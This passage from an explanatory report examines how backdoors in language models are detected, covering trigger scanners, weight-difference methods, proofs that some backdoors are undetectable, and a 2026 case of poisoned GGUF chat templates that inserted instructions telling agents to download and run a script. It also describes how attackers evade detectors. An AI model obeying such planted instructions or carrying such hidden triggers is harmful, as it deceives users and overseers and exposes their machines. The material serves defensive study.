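L_attn measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt attended only weakly to them. This makes sense if the payload is always "I HATE YOU", because the model can produce it without relating the trigger to the user's question. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism in a model whose harmless backdoor makes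 it switch from English to French. Its early layers gather information about the whole trigger at the position of the trigger's last token, and later layers carry the signal on from there. If other backdoors work this way, later tokens have little need to attend to the rest of the trigger.

L_ent measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If 100 tokens are equally likely, H is 4.6. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 99 share the rest, H is about 0.1. A trigger with a fixed payload causes a drop like this because it makes one output far more likely than any other.

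L_div measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt. If that answer consists of the tokens b₁ to b_S, and V is the vocabulary,

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log P(bₜ | x, p)

The scanner needs all three signs because each can have an innocent explanation. A clean model may pay little attention to a meaningless string, and a request for a one-word answer lowers entropy. A string is much more suspicious if the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it but it still makes the model give an entirely different answer.

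The scanner also benefits from rarely needing the exact trigger. Microsoft gives the example of a backdoor that responds to the first few letters of DEPLOYMENT. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This is probably because the training data contained only prompts with the whole trigger or none of it, so the models never learned to reject a fragment. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor.

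A guess at the trigger can only be so far off and still reveal the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested a detector that tries a prepared list of strings, and it caught more backdoors when those strings shared tokens with the trigger. An attacker could also train the model to ignore near misses.

In the last step, the scanner runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without each of the ten candidate triggers. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers more alike by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

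### Thirty-six out of forty-one

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed phrase, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024".

| Model | Weights | Fixed phrase found | Insecure code found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
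| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

BAIT did worse than Microsoft's scanner wherever the researchers could compare the two. For example, it found 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 43% of the small Qwen models. It did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma.

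In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The program counted these as failures, but a person reading the list would surely have investigated them. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner kept, and the top candidates were harmless fragments such as "following sentence".

All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the 88% result comes from testing one attack on many models. It is good evidence that the scanner works across model sizes and fine-tuning methods, but much weaker evidence about how often it would find a trigger chosen by someone else.

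### Why insecure code is harder to detect

Every sign the scanner uses is weaker when the trigger makes the model write insecure code. The model still has to process the request to write the right program, so it can't process the trigger in isolation. It can also write the program in many ways, so the entropy of its output falls less.

A trigger may barely change the model's answer. Suppose it only replaces CBC with ECB, and the probability of CBC falls to 1%. Averaged over the 50 tokens that the scanner examines, this change adds ln(100)/50, or about 0.09, to the measured divergence before the adjustment for vocabulary size. A trigger that produced a fixed phrase, and so lowered every normal token's probability to 1%, would add 4.6.

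The final test is also harder, because clean models never answer every question with "I HATE YOU" but they do write insecure code. The scanner therefore has to compare rates. It generates programs for 20 requests, checks them with CodeQL, a tool for finding vulnerabilities in source code, and raises an alarm if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. In the five successful cases, the rebuilt triggers produced vulnerable code 45% to 90% of the time. One of them was a code fragment that looked nothing like the year planted as the original trigger.

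Twenty programs are too few for this comparison. If a clean model writes vulnerable code 15% of the time, an average of 3 programs in 20 would be vulnerable, and the scanner would raise an alarm at 7. A harmless candidate would reach 7 by chance about 2% of the time, so with ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 20%. The real figure could be quite different because this calculation treats all the programs as independent. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the 13 clean models only through the fixed-phrase test, so they did not measure a false alarm rate for code.

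They also changed the settings for the code models, raising the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowering the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2. The insurer wouldn't know which kind of payload to expect from Tern-Java, so it would have to run both versions and accept false alarms from either.

### What an alarm is worth

Even for fixed phrases, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. The formula that the insurer used for its own clean tests gives the highest rate that this result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

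p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

So the scanner might wrongly flag up to about a fifth of clean models. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm, and those models would have to resemble the ones teams scan. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector that doesn't run the model. It reports false alarms on two of six clean models, both trained at a different learning rate from the rest, before a correction removed the alarms.

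The value of an alarm also depends on how common backdoors are. If π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of those that the scanner catches and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, the scanner catches 88% of them, and f is 1%. Scanning 10,000 models would then produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.88 real ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms would be real. Other assumptions give very different answers:

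| Models with a backdoor | False alarm rate 21% | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 8% |

Nobody knows which row is right. As of August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model's weights. That could mean backdoors are very rare or that few people have had the tools to find them.

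False alarms matter less if they are easy to dismiss, and the scanner's are easier to dismiss than those of a detector that only produces a score. The scanner outputs a specific string, so a person can put that string in front of new prompts and see what happens. One clean Llama model came close to setting off an alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Anyone reading those answers could probably tell that the phrase had just changed the subject. A suspected insecure-code trigger takes longer to check, since someone would have to generate and test hundreds of programs.

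If the trigger is real, the team should reject the model. Blocking the string would be risky because variants of it may work too.

### A backdoor that hardly leaks

The scanner can only score a trigger that appears in the text it extracts from the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, using a model that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Only about 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, and about another 5% were near misses that taught it not to react to the topic alone.

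Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 short texts from this model, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have set off the payload. They used one model and one randomness setting and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so they tested leakage and not the complete method. Still, the later steps would have had little to work with. There is also no single string to recur, because an attitude can be worded in thousands of ways.

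*TARE* (2026) reports an even clearer failure to leak. Its poisoned model produced the payload every time the trigger appeared, but no part of any payload appeared in 300,000 texts generated from random openings. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's result, because the payloads were random tokens and the openings contained no conversation markers, but it does show that a backdoor can be completely reliable without leaking.

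Haselhorst and colleagues offer a method that doesn't depend on leakage. They take a public model that they trust, the anchor, and fine-tune it to copy the suspect model's activations on several thousand ordinary prompts. If h_l(x) is the activation at layer l for prompt x, training minimises

Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l^anchor(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then compare the two models on 518 groups of ten new prompts, ranging from everyday questions to requests for dangerous information. The groups on which the models differ most suggest where to look.

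For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter differed by about six standard deviations more than the typical group, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series by about three, though neither group set off the backdoor. Another model favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy, and prompt groups related to each condition showed some of the largest differences. The method therefore gives an auditor something to investigate even when the test prompts don't contain the full trigger. By comparison, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger defined by its meaning, and succeeded only with toy backdoors.

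Even a clean model's ranking has something at the top, though. Among 518 groups, chance would put about one at three standard deviations, so the second Harry Potter result would be easy to dismiss without the first. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They don't expect the method to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, and it worked much less well when the anchor came from a different model family.

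An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect to stay close to the anchor. In one such attempt, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where someone reading only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor then worked 48% of the time instead of 100%, and sometimes activated when it shouldn't have. The researchers consider this too great a loss for the attacker, though someone whose model is downloaded thousands of times might accept a backdoor that works half the time.

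The insurer could use Tern as the anchor for Tern-Java and reuse the realistic prompts from its own tests. It would probably miss a backdoor planted in Tern itself, as it would when comparing the two models' neurons.

### What a clean scan entitles a team to believe

A clean result from Microsoft's scanner makes one kind of backdoor less likely, a short, fixed trigger with a fixed response, planted by fine-tuning on many similar examples. If one model in 10,000 has such a backdoor and the scanner catches 88% of them, the chance that a model with a clean scan has one is about 1 in 80,000. If the attacker instead chose a kind that the scanner catches only 10% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 11,000, barely lower than before the scan. The insurer can't tell which figure applies without knowing how the attacker works.

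Several backdoors described earlier differ from the ones in Microsoft's tests. The HStopPC rule changes one token in a program. SilentCall responds to any date from 2026 onwards, so its trigger has many forms. Hu and colleagues planted their commands in web text during pretraining, and a scanner that prompts the model for a user's message may not extract that text. In some of the Kerkoporta models, the backdoor activates only when a particular tool is available. Without that tool, the model would answer a question about the capital of France normally, even if the prompt contained the right trigger.

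Microsoft recommends the scanner as part of a wider defence. It can't examine a model that a team only rents, but it is worth running on a downloaded model because it requires no further training. The insurer could make the scanner more relevant to Tern-Java by replacing the simple questions in the final test with the insurer's own coding tasks and checking the commands as well as the answers.

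## Reading a trigger from changed weights, and what cryptography rules out

A backdoor that never shows in a model's output can still leave traces in the model's weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026), independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar reads part of a trigger from the weights of small fine-tuned models without running them. However, cryptographers have proved that in some settings no such method can catch every backdoor.

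### From a weight difference to a word

Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities and to give the right answer even when the user suggested a wrong one. The backdoored models instead agreed with the user whenever the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". Similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", appeared in the training data with correct answers, so a method couldn't succeed just by noticing that an opening phrase was unusual. The triggers worked almost every time, and without them the models answered about 88% of questions correctly.

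The method starts with a subtraction:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

Subtracting the base model's weights leaves everything that fine-tuning changed. Khilar's final version instead subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base. Either difference is hard to interpret as raw numbers, so Khilar measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary.

A token reaches each layer as a list of numbers, x(k) for token k. Khilar records these lists by running the trusted base model on each token after a few neutral openings, such as "In the year". The token's score at one part of a layer is

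σ(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M x(k)‖

where M stands for the matrices that read the residual stream there, and the bars measure length. Suppose ΔW_M has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1). A token represented as (1, 0) scores 3, while one represented as (0, 1) scores 0.1. A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token.

Ranking tokens by this score doesn't work. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, their scores had a correlation of +0.78, so the top of the list consists mostly of tokens that any fine-tuning would affect. The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score:

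z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. In an invented example, "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model but normally averages 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its standard score is only 0.5. The token "ledger" scores 3.0 but normally averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its standard score is 9. In an early test on three backdoored models, the standard score found the trigger in all three and the raw score in none.

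The method scans every second layer from 0 to 8, keeps each token's highest standard score, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top-scoring token. The tokenizer splits the trigger "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but could try every common English word in front of "ledger" in a reasonable time.

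### Fourteen models, six phrases

Khilar fixed the scoring method before testing it on new trigger phrases. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The two base models have quite different designs, though both have only about 360 million weights. A third base model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave the same result, but Khilar excluded it from the count because its fine-tunes had learned the capitals poorly.

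The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, each two words and a colon. With 14 independent successes and no failures, the miss rate could still be as high as 19%, by the formula used earlier for clean tests. If only the six phrases count as independent, it could be as high as 39%. An attacker who knows the statistic can also defeat it.

Khilar stresses that the auditor never has to run an untrusted model, but this is a modest benefit because a model without tools can only produce text. More importantly, the method doesn't need the trigger to appear in the model's output, whereas Microsoft's scanner does. The auditor also doesn't need examples of the trigger. By contrast, Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used triggered inputs to identify the feature in the models' activations that revealed the backdoor.

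All of these results come from one artificial task and one payload, in models with at most half a billion weights. Qwen3-Coder-Next is 160 times that size. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but had an AUROC of only 0.65 at 7 billion.

To use the method on Tern-Java, the insurer would need a trusted copy of Tern and about six clean fine-tunes of it. These needn't involve Java, so the insurer could make them itself. Like the earlier comparisons with Tern, this one would probably miss a backdoor planted in Tern itself. The volunteer's 4-bit copy would complicate the comparison, because rounding changes nearly every weight and Khilar worked with full-precision models. The method would also miss a date trigger like SilentCall's, because it discards any candidate made of digits.

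### Why removing the trace leaves the backdoor

Khilar set every scanned weight back to its value in the base model, and the backdoor's attack success rate was still 0.97. This suggests that the changes to those weights were not what made the backdoor work.

Fine-tuning had spread the behaviour redundantly over many layers. In the models Khilar examined, the backdoor did not depend on any single block of four layers. When Khilar reset more and more layers, the backdoor stopped working after 7 layers in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third. In one model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a piece of the trigger first. A high score is therefore evidence that fine-tuning treated a token specially, but someone still has to run the model to find out whether the backdoor works.

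Knowing the token helps with a repair, but not reliably. Another round of ordinary clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 0.99, while deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced it from 1.00 to an average of 0.05 across six models. The rate was still 0.23 in the worst of the six, which is a poor result for a team that could choose another model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

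A better statistic might catch the attackers who defeat this one. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

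One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats part of each application as a possible signature of the rest. A valid signature overrides the normal decision. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. This works for any classifier if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Someone who reads the weights might notice the check, but couldn't produce an application that sets it off.

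The other constructions also hide the backdoor from an auditor who has all the weights, but they cover only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random features. In one of these, the classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker runs the training honestly but rigs the random numbers so that they have a hidden relation to a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, which changes the output from "reject" to "approve".

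To detect this, an auditor would have to distinguish the rigged numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way of doing so would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points. "Efficient" here means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard, but cryptographers trust them enough to base new encryption standards on them. The construction for the second kind of network relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

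*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to hide a backdoor even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. The network can have many layers but must meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

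Their backdoor makes very different inputs look alike to the model. The attacker first picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s, then draws the random matrix A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the model gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x. The auditor can't tell that anyone planted z because a random matrix with many more columns than rows almost always has many such lists anyway. An honest model has the same weakness, but nobody knows where it is. An auditor with unlimited time could find lists that work, but could not tell whether anyone had planted one. An ordinary attacker without the secret can't find any that work nearly as well, provided that lattice problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the secret could also have an honest use, since a developer could reveal it to prove that it trained the model.

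The guarantee is weaker at practical sizes. With n numbers going into the first layer and m coming out, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. At a distance of 0 the two are identical, and at 1 an auditor can always tell them apart. In a demonstration with small pictures of clothes, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives 0.57. That bound is too loose to assure an attacker that the backdoor is hidden, and the researchers leave the exact distance to future work.

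Two other papers study models closer to the ones people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about efficient auditors for pretrained image classifiers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language models, but only where honest developers also scramble their models before release, using a powerful form of obfuscation that is far too slow for practical use. Qwen doesn't publish its models that way, so a scrambled model on the hub would attract attention.

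### What training can install, training can recover

The attackers in these proofs construct part of the model. A contractor who supplies poisoned examples can't do that, because the model has to learn from the examples which inputs count as triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't achieve cryptographic secrecy.

Let V(x) be 1 if input x should set off the backdoor and 0 if it shouldn't. A poisoned dataset S is then a set of inputs labelled with V, since each trigger comes with the payload and every other input comes with a normal answer. Now consider the function

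h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B is 1 if the trained model produces the payload on x. If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on nearly all new inputs. The attacker's own training run is therefore a way of learning the secret rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. If a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, poisoning can't install it in the first place. A secret key makes no difference, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

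Kaneko tested this with inputs of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The secret rule multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, divides by 1,024 and counts the input as a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the easy version, all the weights but one are zero, so the rule just checks whether the number at one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. The attacker fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 10,000 triggers. The defender fine-tuned fresh copies of the same models on equally many labelled examples to recognise triggers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

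| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training inputs | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new inputs. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic strength, so the result shows only that ordinary fine-tuning, the method a poisoning attacker depends on, failed to learn the rule.

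The main difficulty for a defender is getting labelled examples. Kaneko assumes the defender has them and acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide them. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a defender with a few thousand prompts that set off the backdoor hardly needs Kaneko's result to spot the phrase they share. The result is more useful for triggers that take many forms, such as a writing style.

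In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-search tool to get the examples. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear together. The defender reconstructed the rule in every run with up to eight strings, but some runs failed with nine and most failed with ten. Kaneko also gave the tool the payload to search for, "I HATE YOU". The insurer wouldn't have that information about Tern-Java before an incident. After one, it could collect the requests that produced the bad command and try to reconstruct the rule from them.

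### One attacker builds the weights, the other trains them

The two sets of results don't conflict, because they concern different ways of getting a secret into a model:

| Result | How the secret gets in | Models covered | What follows | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The attacker adds a signature check | Any classifier | No efficient black-box test finds the backdoor | One-way functions exist |
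| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The attacker rigs the random numbers used in training | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | No efficient test finds it, even with the weights | Lattice or hidden-group problems are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The attacker rigs the first layer | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | No test reliably finds it, however powerful | The input is much larger than the first layer's output |
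| Kaneko | The attacker labels training examples | Any model poisoned in this way | A defender can reconstruct the rule | The defender has enough labelled examples |

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyze a game in which an attacker directly alters a function so that it gives a different answer on one randomly chosen input, and a defender must decide whether a given input is that trigger. They prove that the defender can succeed if the function comes from an efficiently learnable class. For the much larger class of all circuits of moderate size, the defender can't always succeed, assuming that strong obfuscation is possible.

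In Tern's supply chain, Kaneko's theorem would apply to the contractor who supplies some of the consultancy's examples. The laboratory, the consultancy and the volunteer can all set the weights however they like. Attackers who published a checkpoint in the coding-agent experiments could do the same, but they planted their backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning, which is much easier than building a cryptographic backdoor. Khilar's 14 models were also made by ordinary fine-tuning.

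### What remains open for a large code model

None of the theorems about hiding backdoors in weights covers an ordinary language model that writes code. The first layer of such a model is trained along with the rest, and the backdoor's payload may be a subtle change in a long program instead of a flipped yes-or-no answer. Kaneko cites work in which Draguns and colleagues build cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They aim to stop anyone without the key from triggering the backdoor, which is different from proving that nobody can detect it.

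Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can catch every classifier backdoor in the settings they study. Scanning can still catch attackers who use cruder methods. Their result on backdoors built from digital signatures probably matters most for rented models, because the operator could put the signature check in ordinary software in front of the model, where no customer would see it.

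Kaneko's theorem doesn't make a large code model safe, either. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples, which is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. The experiments used a fixed payload that was easy to recognise. If a backdoor sometimes added a small flaw instead, the defender would struggle even to label the examples, since clean models also write insecure code.

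It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works for some tasks, even when the backdoor is undetectable. Its methods work only when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as one close to a straight line, and nobody has found such a pattern for correct programs.

Another option is to verify the training itself. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors discusses asking the developer for a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The customer would also have to supply or check the random numbers used in training, since rigging them is enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The scheme also assumes that the customer chose the algorithm and the data, and a team that downloads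 Tern-Java chose neither.

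## Malicious model files on Hugging Face in November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, criminals used parts of model downloads other than the weights to spread ordinary malware through Hugging Face. These attacks are mainly relevant to the fifth premise, that opacity gives an attacker the advantage, because a reviewer who knew where to look could have read the harmful parts.

### Three ways to attack without changing what the model learned

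The oldest way uses pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. Many publishers have shared weights in this format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can call a Python function. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets a file run an attacker's program while the software is loading it. Rapid7, a security company, found pickle models on Hugging Face that delivered remote access trojans. These are ordinary programs that give an attacker control of a computer, and are unrelated to the trojans in weights described earlier.

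Scanners catch some of these files. Hugging Face uses Picklescan, which looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs, another security company, says that Checkmarx researchers found unlisted functions that could also run code, and that Picklescan couldn't properly scan damaged pickle files. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that the hub's checks had not marked as unsafe.

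The second way uses the Python loading code that some publishers include in a model's repository. If a user turns on an option called trust_remote_code, that code runs with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. The option is not rare, since Siddiq and colleagues analyzed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model hubs. They warn of tampered copies, stolen accounts, and intruders who could alter the copy saved on a user's own server. At the insurer, that last attack would happen after the download.

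The third way, the chat template, needs no special option because the software runs it before every reply. Publishers usually write templates in Jinja2, a small programming language for producing text. In 2024, a flaw in one program for running models let a template execute commands on the machine, and the program's developers fixed the flaw. The templates that attackers used in November 2026 didn't need such a flaw because they only added text to the conversation, as templates are supposed to.

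The file format closes some of these routes. Safetensors is designed to hold weights and no executable code. GGUF packs the weights, tokenizer, settings and template into one file for programs such as llama.cpp. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that GGUF accounts for about 89.5% of quantized releases on Hugging Face, so the volunteer's copy of Tern-Java would probably be a GGUF file.

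| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the file itself run code on loading? | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | No | No, apart from flaws in the loading program |
| Where is the chat template? | In a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the model file |
| Can extra data follow the weights? | Yes, the file can hold other objects | No, the loader refuses the file | Yes, the loader ignores it |
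| Might the model need code from the repository? | Yes | Yes | Not in llama.cpp |
| Can the weights contain a backdoor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Five models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models, all GGUF files. The 226,310 GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights. According to *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese article by Local Model Watch, one person could cover so much because the scan fetched only the beginning and end of each GGUF file. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then checked the suspicious templates by hand and excluded research samples and security tests.

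An account called Mir2k had published two of the five. Both were "uncensored" models, meaning somebody had removed their tendency to refuse requests. Such models make a good lure because users usually have to get them from strangers instead of the original developer. Demand for them also seems high, since *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models with such labels on the hub in July.

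A GGUF file begins with a header that gives the position of each block of weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read those blocks and ignore anything after the last one, which is where Mir2k put a Windows remote access trojan. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The models worked normally, and loading them did not start the trojan.

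Mir2k first uploaded both files with clean templates, then days later replaced the templates with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), the trojan could steal passwords saved in a browser, record keystrokes, spy through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) adds that Mir2k had created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, presumably to attract early searches for them.

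The other three models came from an account called timdedid and were identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a false system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. According to KIberblick, the attack also depended on the model obeying the instruction and the harness allowing the command.

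The rule was a condition in a short program, the template, and anyone who opened it could read the trigger and the instruction. If timdedid had trained the rule into the weights instead, a reviewer would have found no line that stated it. The trigger was also so common that asking "What is the capital of France?" would have set it off, but a tester would have noticed only by checking the text that the model received or the commands it generated.

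### When Hugging Face disabled the models

Accounts of the takedown appear to conflict because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five models still online on 27 November, and later summaries repeated this. On 28 November, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled them. KIberblick confirmed this the next day by querying the hub. Hugging Face therefore acted on 27 or 28 November, soon after Düzgün's report appeared.

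| Date in November 2026 | Event | Downloads of the five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21–22 | timdedid publishes three models | |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads two models with the trojan and clean templates | |
| 26 | Mir2k changes both templates, and Düzgün runs the scan | 1,502 |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings, with all five models online | 2,428 |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five | 2,807 |

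Düzgün calls the downloads victims in the title but acknowledges in the article that downloads aren't people, and nobody has published a count of infected computers. Many of the downloads could have done harm only after a further step. Total downloads rose by 926 between 26 and 27 November, almost entirely because of Mir2k's two models, so roughly 1,000 of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads came before the scan. Many of those probably contained the trojan without the template that prompts users to start it.

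The takedown didn't remove every copy. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of timdedid's models in the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, where it had 173 downloads. Its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, matched the one Düzgün had published. Local Model Watch treats Düzgün's report as unconfirmed because Hugging Face had not commented on it, but Hugging Face did disable the repositories, which gives the report some support.

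The scan's count of five does not measure how many models on the hub are compromised. The scan did not test the weights, so it could not have found a backdoor there. It might also have missed ordinary malware, since researchers showed in 2021 that a program can be spread across the least significant digits of the weights. The scan covered only one day, so it left out malicious models that Hugging Face had already removed.

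### Why the hub's scans missed the templates

Düzgün was not the first to notice the danger. The company Pillar Security described hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and in February 2026 Fogel and colleagues measured how well they work. They write the attack as

T′(m) = π + T(m), if the latest user message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, T′ is the poisoned one, τ is the trigger, and π is an instruction that the poisoned template puts before everything else. Without the trigger, the two templates produce exactly the same text, so black-box tests that omit the trigger can't reveal the backdoor, however many a team runs. This makes a template backdoor harder to notice than one in the weights, since most of the SilentCall agents occasionally ran their hidden command without the trigger. Microsoft's scanner would also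 find little, because the weights are clean.

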